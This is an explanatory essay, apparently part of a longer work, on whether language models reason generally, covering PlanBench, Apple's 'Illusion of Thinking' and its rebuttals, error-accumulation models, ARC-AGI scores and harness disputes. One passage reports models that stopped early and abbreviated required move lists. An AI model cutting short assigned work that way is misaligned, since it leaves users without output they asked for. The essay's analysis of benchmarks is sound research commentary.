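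Suppose block A is on block B, which is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. A hand can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The solution is to lift A, put it on the table, lift B and put it on A. A tester can disguise this problem by renaming everything and keeping the rules. "Block" might become "object" and "lift" might become "feast", but the same four actions still solve it. A solver that works from the rules should still solve the disguised version, while one that depends on having read a lot about stacking blocks may not.

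PlanBench, a collection of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, made disguised problems of this kind well known. The ordinary versions were small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. Larger models did better on these, but even the largest got almost none of the disguised ones right. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, treated the results as some of the best evidence against general reasoning.

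The post also pointed out that some of the disguises were unfair. In one, objects "feast" other objects, which goes against normal English usage. Another replaced words with strings such as "aqcjuuehivl8auwt", which a person would find nearly incomprehensible. Its author later added that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did much better on both kinds of problem, and that this should make readers significantly more confident that language models can reason generally.

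Later models do far better still. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight areas, including block stacking, deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some of the block problems had hundreds of blocks. The disguised versions of the tasks used random strings. The models couldn't use tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers also ran conventional planning programs, which search for a plan without using the meanings of the words.

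| System | Ordinary tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer puzzles when the words changed, so it had been relying partly on their meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer, although it wrote much longer chains of thought to achieve this.

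Gemini's success on the disguised tasks probably didn't depend mainly on recognising familiar areas. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised four of the eight areas from their structure alone, and it may have seen similar problems in training. But the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in those four areas (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134). If its success had depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost many more tasks in the areas it never recognised. Noticing that a strange problem has a familiar structure is also a useful step, and people who are good at solving problems do it constantly.

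The totals combine areas with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 ordinary tasks in an area called Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats, but only 16 of 45 in one called Rovers, where the conventional planners solved between 28 and 34. In block problems, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This sensible method works on any problem of this type, so solving many of them is better evidence that a model is reliable than that its steps are varied. The same applies to a result in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), where GPT-5.2 solved all 48 complex block problems in a set, while two conventional planners, given five minutes per problem, solved 22 and 13.

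### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks the shortest solution is seven moves:

1. Move the small disk to the third peg.
2. Move the middle disk to the second peg.
3. Move the small disk onto the middle one.
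4. Move the large disk to the third peg.
5. Move the small disk to the first peg.
6. Move the middle disk onto the large one.
7. Move the small disk onto the middle one.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, because the solver must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the number of moves, while the rules and the method stay the same.

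*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), used this puzzle and three others to study reasoning models. The paper drew newspaper coverage and heated argument among AI researchers. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there. The fourth puzzle involved stacking blocks.

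The main comparison was between two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and versions of the same models without the long chains of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed the moves. A single illegal move meant failure, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

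| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models began to fail almost completely |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2^n − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |

Three further findings seemed to show that length alone didn't explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chains of thought became shorter, though it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. And a model that could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi went wrong by the fourth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. They conclude that reasoning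 models haven't developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

The result with the supplied algorithms is weaker than it sounds, at least for Checker Jumping. The pseudocode in that prompt tries each legal move and backs up at dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm gives the solution, but a model has to keep track of many unfinished parts of the procedure at once.

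### Replies about output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Its main objections are that models ran out of room for their answers, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the same models could solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program.

The token limit doesn't explain the failures. Lawsen himself estimates about 10 tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550, not counting any thinking beforehand. He accepts that the models failed well before the limit, but argues that they chose to stop, and cites outputs stating that the list will be abbreviated. Some probably did stop early, but in Apple's tests the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came around move 40 or 50, and stopping early doesn't produce a wrong move.

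He is right about the impossible puzzles. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original paper counted models as failing when they didn't find one. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases. They reply that most models were already failing with three pairs, where a solution exists.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, and it even solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat were much harder.

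When the boat holds four, one pair can stay aboard and take each of the other pairs across in turn. Everyone is always with their own agent, so no rule is broken. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they all repeat the same procedure, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, the solver has to keep splitting pairs up and reuniting them. The shorter puzzle is therefore much more useful as evidence about variety of steps.

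The same researchers tested whether long answers had caused the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. Gemini still began to fail at about 8 disks. This counts against output limits as the cause, but small slips could still explain the failures, because all 255 moves have to be right however many requests they are spread over.

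A version with two copies of Gemini working together gave stronger evidence that something else was missing. The pair struggled with four or more disks. Their moves were usually legal, but they went back and forth between the same positions without finishing. They seemed to be failing to identify which moves led towards the solution, though this may have had more to do with how the two copies shared the work than with the puzzle.

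### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver knows the method but makes each move correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing T moves is p^T. The Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes at least 1,023 moves, so a solver with 99.9% accuracy per move has a 0.999^1,023 chance of completing it, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
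|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

The solver with 99% accuracy does fairly well with 5 disks and has almost no chance with 10, although its method is the same. A sharp drop in success on longer puzzles therefore doesn't prove that a solver lacks the rule. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports a similar argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who note that a 5% failure rate per step makes failure more likely than success over 15 steps (the chance of success is 0.95^15, or about 46%).

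Slips also explain why models failed so early in the solution. If one move in 100 is wrong, the first mistake will come at about move 100 on average, whether the puzzle takes 200 moves or 1,000. Move 100 is about a tenth of the way through a 10-disk puzzle, which is where models typically went wrong.

But slips at a constant rate can't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If it had made one mistake every 45 moves, roughly the rate its early errors with 8 disks suggest, it would have solved the 5-disk puzzle only about half the time. Its error rate must have risen with the number of disks. Occasional slips are an even less plausible explanation for failures on short puzzles. To fail 95% of the time on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, a solver would have to get about one move in four wrong. River Crossing with three pairs is therefore better evidence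 for Apple's conclusion than the Tower of Hanoi, which received most of the attention. However, this evidence comes from models of early 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve that puzzle a few months later.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the rising error rate. As a model writes a long answer, it has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter for the next one. They suggest that it does this slightly inaccurately, that the inaccuracies build up with length, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, for the amount of noise, and q, for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

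accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent slips that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two lengths. So accumulating noise produces a long stretch of near-perfect answers and then a steep fall, which can easily look like a sudden loss of understanding.

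They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks randomly, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the model an exact rule for which disk to move each time. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds that the last 1 is third from the right, and moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed, so the collapse can happen even when a model doesn't need to find the method. The formula fitted the accuracy curve well, but this doesn't prove that noise is the cause, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves.

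Two of the tasks came from *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues suggested that language models are fundamentally unable to combine simple operations reliably. One is long multiplication. The other is to choose numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing any two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 5, 10, 7, the best choice is 3, 5 and 7, which total 15, even though this leaves out the 10. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted both tasks, which supports a simpler explanation than fundamental inability. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became much better at multiplication when the prompt told it to treat numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. With that prompt, it did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt.

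The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. It worked again when the researchers told the model which method to use, so they think it probably failed because the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Variety of steps includes having several methods, but that helps only if the solver chooses well among them.

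### Separating slips from a missing rule

The best way to tell whether a solver is making occasional slips or lacks part of the rule is to give it each position of the puzzle separately, ask for one move, and repeat this many times. Slips should be rare, spread over many positions, and vary between attempts, while a solver that lacks part of the rule should keep making the same mistake in the same positions.

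In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested several models on structured puzzles, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2. They included the best strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% in any position. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but it got some moves wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15.

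Voting shows the difference between these patterns clearly. In one of the methods that Pushkin and Abbé tried, a model proposes a move repeatedly until one proposal is three votes ahead. If it makes the same mistake with probability e and is otherwise right, the mistake wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)³)

With an error rate of 8%, the chance that the vote is wrong is less than 0.1%. With an error rate of 60%, it is about 77%, so voting makes things worse. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle when it chose each move once, without voting, and voting raised its success rate to only 16%.

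Having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its proposals disagreed helped more, raising the rate to 56%. The model could then also solve most puzzles with 13 of each colour. So it could often find the right move in the difficult positions, but only if it looked at where the moves led. Different models also had trouble in different positions, which suggests that the puzzle has no especially difficult point.

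*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) is more pessimistic about such failures. It argues that models which choose one step at a time tend to make short-sighted choices early and rarely recover, even when the situation is completely predictable. It calls this a structural limitation, but also finds that looking ahead and judging whole sequences of moves helps a lot. The problem therefore seems to lie more in choosing one step at a time than in a permanent limit on language models.

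These results suggest that o4-mini's failures on the Tower of Hanoi are mostly slips, while its failures on Checker Jumping are more systematic. To find out whether a model can discover the strategy itself, a tester would have to repeat the one-move test without giving the model the strategy. A model that did well only when given the strategy would be able to follow it but not discover it.

### Paper, people and programs

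Shojaee and colleagues give no human scores for their puzzles, so these failures alone don't show that models lack an ability people have. It isn't obvious that people would do well. At one move every three seconds, a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 51 minutes. A person without paper or physical disks would have to remember the position of all ten throughout, and I expect almost nobody would finish without a mistake. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that people aren't fully general reasoners without tools either. Its example is seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but is extremely hard to play in one's head.

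The fairest comparison, though, is between a model and someone who has a pencil, plenty of paper and no computer, because the model can use its chain of thought as paper. It can write down the position after every move and check it. A person would also probably do much better on a disguised block problem with paper than in her head, because she could write a glossary and translate the problem back into blocks.

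A person with a computer would normally solve a large Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models to write one that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports that they were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, though he ran too few trials to estimate accuracy reliably. He concludes that the models understood the algorithm and that Apple had tested their ability to type out long lists.

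Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. They compare a model that uses such a program to a student who wants to use software on an integration exam. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands integration.

Both have a point, because the two tests measure different things. Someone who wants the disks moved should accept the program, which achieves the goal more reliably than any handwritten list. The program also shows that the model has a method that works for any number of disks, though the model could have copied it from memory rather than worked it out. It leaves open whether the model could carry out a long series of steps in a task that no program can complete, such as a negotiation.

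Apple's researchers accept that tool use is informative when no ready-made program exists and the solver has to reason its way to one. A test could therefore allow programs but change the puzzle's rules. If disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, the usual program fails because it moves the largest disk straight from the first peg to the third. Three disks now take 26 moves instead of 7. A model that writes a working program for this rule has adapted its method, unless it has already seen the variant. It probably has, since the variant is well known, so a tester would do better to invent an unpublished rule.

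## Testing problems the model has not met before

Testing a model on an unpublished rule for moving disks would show whether it can adapt one familiar method. A stronger test would use many problems that have little in common with each other or with the training data, so the model has to find new steps each time. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure of this ability in 2019, along with a set of puzzles that has since grown into a series of tests.

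### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. He argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about, without making it more intelligent, by writing the solution into the program or by supplying so many examples that almost every situation resembles one the program has already met. With unlimited examples, a program could play any video game by looking up the most similar past situation and repeating what worked.

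One of his cases is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. A person that good would probably have adjusted to the new strategies, because people learn the game from far less practice and so must rely on more general abilities. As with exam passes, a high score on a familiar task is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

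In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × GD / (P + E)]

where

- ω (omega) is how much the judge values the task, and θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving it;
- GD is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that the system could not take from its practice or from what it had at the start;
- P is the system's *priors*, the share of the solution that it had at the start;
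- E is its *experience*, the amount of relevant new information it received while practising.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game to the same standard. For both, ω and θ are 1, GD is 0.5 and P is 0.2. If the first needs an E of 0.3 and the second an E of 0.8, the first scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the second 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. A third program, whose makers stored the whole solution in advance, has a GD of 0, so it scores 0 however well it plays. The measure can therefore distinguish System B in the earlier toy case from its imitator C, while the formulas of Legg and Hutter and of Goertzel could not.

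Like Legg and Hutter's score, this one cannot be calculated exactly, because GD, P and E also depend on the lengths of the shortest possible programs. P is especially hard to estimate for a language model, because it depends on how much of each solution was already in trillions of tokens of training text. In practice, Chollet addresses this by choosing tasks that require almost no knowledge and that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

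*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. That is enough for judging a system's problem-solving steps, because a system has no skill yet at a truly unfamiliar problem and has to acquire some.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's puzzles are called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of grids of coloured cells, each pair showing a starting grid and the finished result, and has to work out the rule. It then receives a new starting grid and must draw the result, choosing its size and getting every cell right. In one puzzle, a diagonal line hits a red obstacle and bounces off. In another, the solver has to count the objects and pick the one that appears most often.

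The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. The only prior knowledge they require is what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small groups can be counted and compared.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which describes the whole series in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

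| Version | Introduced | What the solver does | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Works out a rule from pairs of grids | About 30 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules or steps to combine | About 300 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays a game without instructions | A few minutes for most games |

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but nobody explains what these do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. To make sure players couldn't win by luck, the designers required that a program pressing buttons at random fail to finish any level except the easy first one in a million steps.

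The designers also tested the games for novelty. They judged two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is close to the rule adopted earlier for counting goals. A high score across these games is therefore better evidence of varied steps than a high score on many versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

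ARC Prize says the games also test goal-setting. More exactly, they test whether a player can discover a goal that the designers chose. This ability is useful, but it is different from choosing one's own goals.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people solved each game, not that each person solved them all. To compare models with people on each level, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses data from about 500 members of the public and takes the median number of actions among those who finished the level. This leaves out people who gave up, so the standard is somewhat higher than a typical person's performance.

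The score for a level is

score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. Later levels count for more. A model with a total of 62.7% could have finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or finished fewer levels more efficiently, so the total is not the percentage of levels it finished.

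### Scores since 2020

Progress on the first version was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. The 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2, and the winner reached 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

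Chollet's measure concerns efficiency, so accuracy alone is weak evidence about it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions partly for this reason.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. The table gives results on ARC Prize's Standard harness. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the blogger Alberto.

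| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at release, as rescored | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so any level it finished would earn at least 4%. The early models' average of 0.50% therefore means that they left the great majority of levels unfinished, not just that they were inefficient.

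The Decoder described the baseline in March as the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's September post uses the median, which is easier to match. The change can explain only a little of the rise, because even if the median player took twice as many actions as the second-best, the score on a finished level would at most quadruple.

### What each harness lets the model remember

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and discards the model's reasoning after each action, except for any notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses older material when the record gets long. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

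The dispute about these features began with the previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it kept its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, against the official 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI reported that scores tripled, so the 38.3% and 7.8% may come from different sets of games.

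Chollet replied that a harness must not contain knowledge about the test, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if the tester reports them and their cost. The Decoder's March report shows why he excludes knowledge about the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that researchers had built by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness.

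The right figure depends on the comparison. The 62.7% is the right one for measuring progress between models, because the earlier scores come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different tests.

The higher figure seems a fairer measure of whether Astra can work its way through an unfamiliar game. The people in the baseline didn't forget their reasoning after every move, and letting the model keep its reasoning gives it no extra information about the game. TNW's title overstates the harness's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar settings, so much of the difference between that and 99.9% probably comes from the model.

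Astra's note-taking was still a weakness. At its highest reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% when it kept its reasoning and 62.7% when it had only its notes, so the notes left out things it needed. A careful person with a notebook might have had a smaller drop in score.

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the parts of each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for two changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. This is quite good evidence that its problem-solving steps vary, since it built new methods as new obstacles appeared. But the people in the baseline had no computer or scratch paper, so that test can't be used to compare Astra with them.

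In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. When it kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and they don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize has not raised its standard since it launched ARC-AGI-3, when it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

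### Whether developers trained for this kind of puzzle

A model may have trained on many puzzles similar to one it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. A model generates puzzles in the style of the published ones and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one will probably resemble something in the training data, so the model won't need to learn much to solve it, even though it hasn't seen the answer.

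ARC Prize thinks that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct colours. The model had clearly learned a lot about these puzzles in training, though this doesn't show how much of its score depended on that knowledge.

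ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem now that its format is public. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 was the first record-holder developed after the benchmark's release. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

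Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used in training. One bad game could also be due to chance. But we would expect this pattern from a model that had become very familiar with one type of puzzle and only slightly better at learning new types. Giving GPT-6 Astra a private set in an unfamiliar style would help show which kind of improvement it has made.

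The number of actions measures only part of what Chollet's formula calls E, the experience a player gets during the game. It leaves out P, which includes whatever a model learned from similar games beforehand. A person who has played puzzle games for years may also need fewer moves than someone who has never played one, so comparing Astra's efficiency with the general public's doesn't show which learns better from the same starting point.

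*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also objects that tests like these may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success elsewhere, and he compared his hopes for ARC with earlier, mistaken hopes about chess. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved but done badly on GDPx, the test of long professional tasks. Safety filters probably account for part of the poor result, but the games are still a poor guide to how a model will do on such work.

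### Open problems in mathematics

Nobody has written down the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, so a model cannot have seen it before. Puzzle designers cannot guarantee this for their puzzles. Mathematicians can also check a proposed proof line by line.

The research organisation Epoch AI has a set of 68 open problems of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. This is a reasonable score by human standards, since a mathematician who spent a week on each problem might well solve none. The result is modest evidence that Astra can find steps nobody had found for those problems, but not that it can do so whenever a problem requires it.

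The fixed budget matters because it lets evaluators count the failures. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving any given open problem, and its developer tries it on 200. The developer can expect about six successes, and a list of those six would look very impressive if the developer didn't mention the other 194. The successes would be real, but readers could learn almost nothing from the list about how the model would do on the next problem.

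OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. A correct proof would be much stronger evidence than a solution to an obscure problem, because many mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture. But OpenAI made the claim in passing while arguing that a test had underrated its model, and the claim should carry little weight until independent specialists have checked the proof.

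Even a correct proof of an open problem may use only familiar steps. The problem might have needed just a known technique that nobody had thought to apply, or a long search through cases that nobody had the patience for. Reading the proof can help show which kinds of steps it used. It would also help to know how much the researchers contributed, since if one of them suggested the key idea, the model did not find the most important step itself.

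### Whether success at many tasks predicts success at new ones

Language models can do far more tasks every year, and it is tempting to infer that they will soon handle truly new ones. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risks of AI, questioned this inference in a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* The two were discussing when AI might far surpass people, but much of their argument concerns what current success shows. Benson-Tilsen reconstructs the view he opposes as follows:

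1. AI systems now do many tasks that they couldn't do before.
2. They may still do much worse at tasks that are truly novel or creative.
3. The range of tasks has been growing to include more novel ones, and this will continue.
4. Therefore current research will soon produce systems that succeed at truly novel tasks.

He then asks, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" He thinks the models improved largely by absorbing what people had written, and that this source will run out. He compares the inference to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other technologies.

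He also thinks that when a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people should conclude partly that the model is more intelligent than they expected and partly that the task required less intelligence than they expected. In his view, people draw only the first conclusion.

Demski accepts much of this. He had found that models could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, about as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. He compares them to students who have memorised the textbook without doing the exercises. But he thinks current models are slightly creative, and that larger models and better training will make them more so. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's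 code. Benson-Tilsen replies that the model is only attaching a label to ideas it already has.

Demski also worries that critics will keep redefining creativity as whatever models can't yet do. He is right that this would make the claim impossible to test, so it helps that Benson-Tilsen named three things he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: devise many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, and match the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

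By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of vastly superhuman AI by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. This change shows only roughly how much the argument changed his mind about whether models can solve new problems, because the forecast also depends on much else.

Benson-Tilsen said that a trained language model had only a tiny amount of fluid intelligence. Astra's later result counts against this, at least for models of late 2026, because Astra worked out the rules of games it hadn't seen before and invented notation to keep track of them. The result also supports Demski's side, since it is a clear case of success extending to tasks on which models had almost completely failed six months earlier.

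Benson-Tilsen had already argued before this result that benchmarks are poor tests of general intelligence because they tend to consist of short, somewhat stereotyped tasks with clear feedback. All three descriptions fit ARC-AGI-3 fairly well. If developers trained models on similar games, the result also gives less support to the induction, because the success would come from making another kind of task familiar.

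Demski complained that models' attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. The two solved mathematical problems show that some attempts now avoid such errors. These results don't refute Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts, because solving a problem that someone else has stated is different from inventing an idea that others find worth studying.

### How many examples a learner needs

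Benson-Tilsen's third prediction reflects the common objection that language models aren't intelligent because they need far more examples than people do. He later restated it in terms of reading, saying he doubts that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40 could match the best models of 2025.

Someone who reads two books a week from the age of 10 to 40 reads about 3,100 books. At 100,000 words each, that is about 310 million words. Ten times as much would be about 3.1 billion words, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The first training run for Olmo 3, described earlier, used 5.5 trillion tokens, over a thousand times more than even that larger amount.

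Evolution probably explains some of the gap, because a child's innate knowledge guides what they look for. Chollet agrees that people are born with useful assumptions about objects, numbers and space, but he argues that genes can pass on only a little such information, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. No child inherits knowledge of tax law or French, so innate knowledge can't replace thousands of libraries of text.

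Demski answers that the gap may come from how companies choose to build models. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters. He reports that some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen points out that this is much worse than current models. Demski replies that the researchers had small budgets, and that models incapable of learning efficiently shouldn't have got even that far. The result counts against the strongest version of the objection, but a model at GPT-2's level can't do most of the things that make people call later models intelligent.

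The *Nature* comment replies that a slow learner can end up as good as a fast one. This works for skills the model already has, since a patient who needs a letter translated has no reason to care how much text the translator read in training. It doesn't work when there are too few examples to train on. If a language has a few hundred speakers and almost no written texts, a child who grows up among them will learn it, but a model that needs millions of sentences can't.

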